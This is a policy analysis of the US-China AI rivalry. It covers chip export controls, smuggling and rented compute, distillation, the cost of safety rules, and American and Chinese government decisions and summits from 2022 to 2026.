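Distillation is harder to measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large campaigns to copy their models, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among those responsible. The evidence is in the companies' own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the copiers spread their requests over many accounts to hide where they came from. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on China, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories' published research shows real innovation. There appears to be no good public estimate of how many months distillation saves these laboratories.

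Apart from Huawei's chips, most of the chips that Chinese companies use come from abroad. Chinese-made chips had about 41 per cent of China's market in 2025, while Nvidia had more than 90 per cent before 2023. Renting compute abroad may matter more than smuggling chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. The 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March come to only about 690,000. The report forecast that rented compute would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before Washington restricted renting in November.

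The figure for rented compute can only be rough. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and may not know themselves. The US government didn't know either, since officials began to map the trade only in August, after the release of Kimi K3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

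Smuggling leaves even less evidence. *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, by the reporter Qianer Liu, says an Israeli security company found 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. That proves some chips get through, but 32 is a tiny number. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. However, a chip rented legally in Malaysia could leave the same trace.

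Estimates of total smuggling are much larger. The think tank Institute for Progress projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. In the second case, smuggled chips would make up about two-thirds of the compute China added. This figure and the allegation that $10 billion worth of chips reached China both suggest large-scale smuggling, but neither is a direct count of smuggled chips.

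### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Alexander tested the claim that safety rules would make America lose its lead. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. Laws in California and New York mainly required the biggest companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic risks. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million, or a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People at AI companies told him that delay and paperwork would bring the total to about 1 per cent of the training cost. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With these added costs, a model that would have been 10 times the size of China's best would be about 9.8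 times the size.

Using Rhodium's estimate of a sixfold advantage, the same rules would reduce the lead from 6 to about 5.9. If a tenfold advantage is equivalent to a lead of one to two years, a 2 per cent increase in costs would shorten the lead by only three to six days. The result hardly depends on the size of the lead, so Alexander's conclusion still holds for the rules he considered.

By late 2026, however, some people wanted rules that would deliberately slow development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and in November he proposed principles for a law. One principle would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the training of its next model by at least six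 weeks.

| Change | Effect on the compute lead in 2027 | Effect on the lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure rules that add 2% to costs | 6 times to 5.9 times | 3 to 6 days lost |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model | None | Up to 2 to 3 months lost |
| Strict chip controls | 6 times to 12 times | About 4 to 7 months gained |

The time effects in the top and bottom rows use Alexander's conversion, which may overstate them. It implies that a sixfold advantage is worth nine to 19 months, while the measured lag is four to seven months. If the measured lag is the better guide, strict chip controls would gain only about one and a half to three months, roughly as much time as the longest waits could lose. Some of that time would not be lost, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but delays could add up if every new model had to wait.

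A wait of two or three months would seriously reduce a US lead of four to seven months, but testing and disclosure rules would not. Rhodium Group describes the case for combining a wait with strict chip controls, which is that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too.

Alexander supports AI safety rules and wants America to win, so his estimate suits his views. But he also says some regulation could do real harm, such as Colorado's law on biased algorithms, which puts duties on schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. It could slow adoption, the area where he thinks China is most competitive. Some safety rules could help protect America's lead by making it harder for spies to steal models.

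### Can China overtake?

Measurements of capability give good reason to fear that China is close behind, but little reason to fear that it is about to take the lead. Chinese models have been several months behind American ones for most of the time since 2023, and Chinese companies would probably need far more chips to move ahead and stay there. China could take the lead in the 2030s if its chip industry grows quickly, or sooner if a Chinese laboratory finds a much better method, though American companies would try to copy it.

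A lag of four to seven months is also well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028. How much this matters depends on how far AI will take over AI research, which is disputed, because a company with six times as many chips could run roughly six times as many automated researchers.

### Constraint or choice

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool for the whole economy and are not trying to reach AGI. He thinks Chinese companies are mostly competing to make models efficient, get people to use them, and put AI into machines such as cars and robots. He attributes this to a shortage of chips and capital and to Beijing's priorities. China's strength in manufacturing makes robots an obvious choice in any case.

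The opposing view is that Chinese companies would build on the American scale if they had the chips. An anonymous post on longform.social notes that three Chinese start-ups had decided to increase their training budgets cautiously, and calls "bigger doesn't help" a "convenient conclusion" for companies whose hardware can't run bigger models economically. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). That size suggests Moonshot has not given up on scale, although parameters are an imperfect guide to compute because a model may use only some of them at a time.

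Demand for chips supports the same conclusion. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs. However, growing numbers of customers could explain this demand, just as they could explain Chinese executives' complaints about the chip shortage.

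Both views can be right, one about the Chinese companies that want to build AGI and the other about officials in Beijing. It may be hard to tell from a company's published models whether it can't get chips or doesn't want them.

Beijing's treatment of the chips it is allowed to buy is a better clue to its intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce until at least 2028. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the rivalry by then should want all of them. Rhodium Group finds that Beijing is instead trying to do without American chips so that China will learn to make its own, which looks like preparation for a contest lasting decades.

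Until November, Chinese companies could rent better chips than the H200 abroad, so Beijing's refusal to let them buy it did them little harm. That month, as Parekh describes, Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. If Beijing now lets its companies buy H200s in bulk, a shortage of chips was probably holding them back. If it still refuses, self-reliance probably matters more to it than speed, although it might also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again.

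## What the two governments did, 2022 to 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far better chip than any Washington had allowed Chinese companies to buy in the previous two years. Three days later he signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that fifty sets of rules would slow it down. Officials defended both decisions as ways to keep the United States ahead of China.

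The US government has wanted to stay ahead of China in AI throughout this period, but it has reversed its policies several times. Because that aim didn't change, it can't explain the reversals by itself. The timing of each decision, the reasons officials gave and their other aims at the time help show how much rivalry does explain.

### The first chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI delivered its final report to Congress in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "must win the AI competition" with China, which they considered an equal in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. The commission thought America could compete without "severing all technology commerce" with China, according to South China Morning Post's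 *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

In July 2022 Congress approved $52 billion for chips, more than the commission's leaders had suggested. One reason was rivalry with China. Another, which Schmidt and Work also cited, was a chip shortage that had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion.

On 16 September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for export controls. Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He added that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which showed that export controls could wear an adversary down.

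Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed the controls. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists what now needed a licence:

- advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them
- parts for Chinese supercomputers
- machines for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and better
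- work by Americans to support such factories.

Officials said that China used these technologies to build weapons, plan military operations and commit human rights abuses.

The October 2022 controls are the best evidence that rivalry has caused American policy. They were aimed at China, they cost American companies sales, and there was no public campaign for them. They came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so alarm about chatbots can't explain them. The announcement didn't mention AGI, and officials were publicly worried about the Chinese army and police, not yet about a race to superintelligence.

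A year later Commerce extended the controls to the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this licence requirement on 31 May 2026, apparently because exporters had been overlooking it.

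### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put AGI at the top of its list of recommendations to Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the Pentagon give the project a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill its orders before almost any others.

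The commissioners defined AGI both as AI that at least matches people in every area of thought and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is close to superintelligence, so it isn't clear what Congress would have been funding.

The commissioners wrote that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the leading power, weaken and constrain it and its democratic allies, and make every other country more dependent on Chinese goods. They feared decline and dependence, but did not warn that China would rule the United States.

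Congress did not set up the programme, although Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for beating China and little interest in regulating AI. Companies were already spending heavily on the same goal, which gave Congress a good excuse not to fund the programme. Politicians who were sure that China was about to reach AGI might have funded it anyway, as Roosevelt's government did when it feared a German atomic bomb.

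### Chips for other countries

The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January, five days before it left office. The framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. Most other countries faced a cap, typically equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips over two years. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

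Biden's officials feared that chips sold to countries such as Malaysia would end up serving China, so their framework for chip exports put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rules, but on 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce them. It said the rules burdened American companies and insulted the second-tier countries. Industry and allied governments had also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce plans for huge data centres using American chips.

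Supporters of the reversal also cited the threat from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI tsar, argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei. Biden's officials had feared instead that China would get American chips. Both fears were reasonable, but losing customers was the more distant danger. China had no chips to spare for export, as Huawei showed when it put off its foreign sales in 2026.

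The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It proposed to offer other countries the whole American technology stack, check where exported chips were, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines and press allies to copy American restrictions. It also called for testing powerful models for national security risks, and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI funding. Parts of the plan could appeal to chip sellers, opponents of chip sales, safety researchers and opponents of regulation.

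### Chips for China

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing controls. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on unsold stock and cancelled orders. In July the administration reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in an interview that the government wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the reversal was also part of a trade deal in which China would resume sales of rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the H20 in China.

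That December, Trump approved sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent cut. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 is six to seven times as powerful as the H20. China was no less of a rival in December than in April, and if anything it looked stronger, since its laboratories had kept releasing good models. Rivalry therefore can't explain why the administration stopped sales of the H20 in April and approved the more powerful H200 eight months later.

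The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused nearly all applications to sell the H200 in China, but would now judge each one on its merits. They cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Sellers had to certify that American customers would not have to wait, that no military user was involved and that the buyer would keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

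The rule also limited China to half as many of each type of chip as American customers had received. If Americans had bought two million H200s, China could buy up to one million. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead, but this cap required only a two-to-one lead in each type of chip sold to China.

Two details fit poorly with a plan to restrain China. The easier policy covered only chips exported from the United States, although factories in Taiwan make them. Sending the chips through America for testing allowed Washington to collect its 25 per cent as an import duty. Officials would also still normally refuse licences for sales to Chinese companies in third countries, so a Shanghai company had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre at home, where American officials have little access, than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

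Few orders came. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese were trying to build their own range of chips and were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

### The rule on renting chips

Commerce had long known about one suspicious route to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives the official account. In 2024 the department began to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The House also passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing power.

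The administration did not act until November 2026. After scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, before he testified to Congress. Bessent publicly accused Commerce of restricting sales to Megaspeed too late. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which appeared the following Monday, 16 November.

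When asked about the delay, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," he said. Trump was therefore willing to believe that his own commerce secretary had put good relations with China ahead of denying it chips, and he didn't seem to find that unreasonable.

The rule is strict. Its threshold for "significant" compute is equivalent to about 760 H100s (converted from the department's units, as given by Morrison Foerster), less than 1 per cent of what Huawei probably has at Horinger. Operators must add together sites that work as a single system. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, so officials may still soften the details.

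The same rule formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion framework, but it also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, that had all been in Biden's second tier. After eighteen months, the Trump administration had returned to part of the policy it had abandoned, for the same reason Biden's officials had adopted it. The main difference is the exemption for American-owned buyers, which benefits American cloud companies.

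### Safety rules at home

In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. His officials were preoccupied with China and tightened the chip controls that same month, so they clearly didn't think beating China required leaving American companies alone. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California came close to enacting a much tougher law, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused many deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Opponents, including a campaign that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, warned that the bill would help China. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on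 29 September.

Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give people a false sense of security, and that it applied whether or not a model was being used for anything risky. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he was plainly thinking about the local economy.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By then DeepSeek had released R1, and the American lead looked much smaller. If fear of China had decided the veto, he would have had more reason to reject the second bill than the first. But SB 53 required much less of companies, and some of them had stopped objecting.

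In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and Ted Cruz promoted the idea in the Senate as a way to beat China. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Senators were worried about children, musicians whose voices AI could copy, and the right of states to make their own laws. Josh Hawley, a Republican who feared both China and the technology companies, was one of the proposal's main opponents. He had introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China almost completely.

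Trump tried again in November, writing that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules. Congress left the idea out of that year's defence bill, and he then signed his December order. In it, he set up a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order could only discourage states from regulating AI until a court or Congress agreed with him. He also used it to ask Congress to spare state laws on child safety, which suggests that he understood why the Senate vote had gone so badly.

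The China argument has therefore done little to change American law on AI safety. Companies and the White House used it to oppose SB 1047 and to support overriding state laws. The governor vetoed SB 1047 but gave other reasons, and attempts to override the states failed in Congress twice in 2025. The argument may have done more to discourage Congress from passing national safety rules, but Congress passes few laws on any technology and might not have acted anyway.

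### Three summits

The two presidents met three times in 2026.

| Meeting | What the two sides announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and boards to manage trade and investment | Export controls, and how to discuss AI |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | What counts as an incident, and what each side must tell the other |
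| Shenzhen, November | An action plan for relations and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Chips, export controls and tariffs |

In May 2026 both governments called their relationship one of strategic stability, but they seem to have meant different things. According to Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reported few major new deals and described the competition as unchanged. Fudan University was more hopeful and credited the meeting with making talks on AI more practical.

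The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that AI was at the top of the agenda by September because people had become worried that it might cause a catastrophe. Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in talks the weekend before. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it.

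The White House soon made clear that it had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. The analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

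The September agreement is compatible with an all-out race, because two governments can warn each other about an accident without slowing down. The agreement might prevent a war that neither side wants, for example if an AI system attacked a power station and the victim had to decide quickly whether the other government was responsible.

The US and China described their Shenzhen agreement on military decisions differently, which makes it a weaker commitment. Bessent said that neither side should start a major military operation without human involvement. In Xinhua's account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi only called on both countries to keep AI under human control, and the account doesn't mention an agreement about weapons. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear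 weapons. Bessent's version goes further than that, but neither government has published a text of the Shenzhen agreement.

Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He and Xi held hands and hugged briefly, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits and Xi had improved his standing.

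The two men met on the day the November chip rule took effect. Beijing may have gone ahead with the meeting because it judged that it had more to gain from lower tariffs, or that Chinese companies would find another way to get compute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the rule among the things that could still damage relations.

### China's proposals

China has asked for international rules on AI more consistently than the United States has. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative called for human control of AI, risk-based testing and an equal right for every country to develop the technology. It also opposed the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries.

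The timing was probably a coincidence, but a government that accepted the whole proposal would have to give up its export controls, because Beijing's idea of good governance includes an end to the restrictions on China. When American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

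In July 2025, three days after the US government published its AI action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Many of those governments fear being left out, and the offer also brings China customers and diplomatic support.

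Chinese commentators have been suspicious of American interest in safety. State media and other writers quoted by Asia Times said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Some of the experts in Sputnik's article described American calls to slow AI down as another form of containment.

This view has some support. Amodei wants companies to develop AI more slowly and wants stricter chip controls on China. Together, these proposals would slow both countries and leave America ahead. Washington tightened its controls within two months of agreeing to the dialogue, as the commentators had predicted.

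Americans disagree about whether to slow AI down, but the commentators treat the United States as one actor. Those who want to slow down are mostly researchers, campaigners and some company executives, while the Trump administration has rejected the idea. If Washington were using a slowdown to contain China, it would presumably have proposed one. The experts in Sputnik also considered American calls to speed up a form of containment. By that reasoning, no American position on AI could count as evidence of good faith, including one that would make China safer.

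### One fear, opposite policies

Americans who wanted to beat China have recommended opposite answers to most of the main questions about AI.

| Question | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should China be able to buy good chips? | No, because it will use them for weapons and surveillance (2022). | Yes, because otherwise it will rely on Huawei (2025 and 2026). |
| Should other countries face limits on chips? | Yes, because the chips may reach China (January 2025 and November 2026). | No, because the buyers may turn to China (May 2025). |
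| Should the government pay for AGI? | Yes, because China may get there first (2024). | No, because companies will win if the government removes obstacles (2025). |
| Should Congress regulate AI? | Yes, because otherwise China will write the world's rules (Schumer, 2023). | No, because rules will let China catch up (Cruz, 2025). |

Officials who all want to beat China could still choose different columns, depending on what they mean by winning, whether they think China will give up or try harder when it can't buy chips, and whether they expect the contest to last three years or thirty. Chip controls work best in a short contest, so an official who expects a long one might prefer to sell China chips, hoping that Chinese chipmakers will lose customers and fall behind.

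Fear doesn't settle these questions either. An official terrified of Chinese domination might support or oppose selling the H200. Fear makes people care more about the outcome, so they argue harder for whatever they already thought would work. It also lets a company or department present what it wants for other reasons as a matter of national survival.

Beijing's choices look just as contradictory. It has objected to Washington withholding chips but has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. It did both because it doesn't want to depend on the United States.

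However, rivalry does seem to rule out some policies for the United States. Other causes decide much of what it does within those limits. Since 2022 neither Biden nor Trump has let China buy Nvidia's best AI chips, although Nvidia would have made a great deal of money and Beijing would have given something valuable in return. Neither president has accepted a binding limit on American AI development. Trump has reversed himself on the H20, on the second-tier countries and on how much to talk to Beijing, but not on the best chips or a binding limit.

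### Trade, companies, presidents and fear of AI

Trade bargaining explains the timing of several decisions better than rivalry does. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any business at least half owned by companies on the list. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, with special scrutiny of buyers who would use them for advanced chips or military AI. Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea on 30 October to suspend both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the American half of the agreement in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). Washington had described its measure as necessary for national security, but suspended it within six weeks to get minerals that American factories needed.

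China still has that leverage. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments of critical minerals back to adequate levels, according to the fact sheet reported by The Korea Times. The fact sheet also included a promise of better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the final decision on those tariffs will probably come in Miami in mid-December. The November chip rule is the main exception to this pattern. Trump let it go ahead while he was still bargaining, but by then the Nvidia affair had made inaction embarrassing at home.

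Company interests explain some decisions better than others. Nvidia wanted to sell the H20 and the H200 and got permission for both. American cloud companies kept their access to chips in Southeast Asia when others lost it. But the controls of 2022 and 2023 and the November 2026 rule hurt Nvidia, even though it was one of the most valuable companies in the world. Companies seem to get their way most easily when the president already wants a deal, and less easily when security officials or Congress are paying attention.

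The change of president in January 2025 explains why Biden's safety order and his diffusion framework disappeared, but not why the H20 went from permitted to restricted and back within four months, all under Trump. The people around him disagreed, and the outcome depended on who had his attention and what he was negotiating that month.

Fear of AI itself has influenced policy more than the talk of racing suggests. It led California to pass SB 53, helped defeat the ten-year ban on enforcing state laws and put AI at the top of the summit agenda in September 2026. Both this fear and rivalry contributed to the incident channel, since an accident is more dangerous when the country it harms suspects an attack. A White House that cared only about beating China might have agreed to the channel because of that danger alone, but it would have had little reason to make AI the main subject of a summit.
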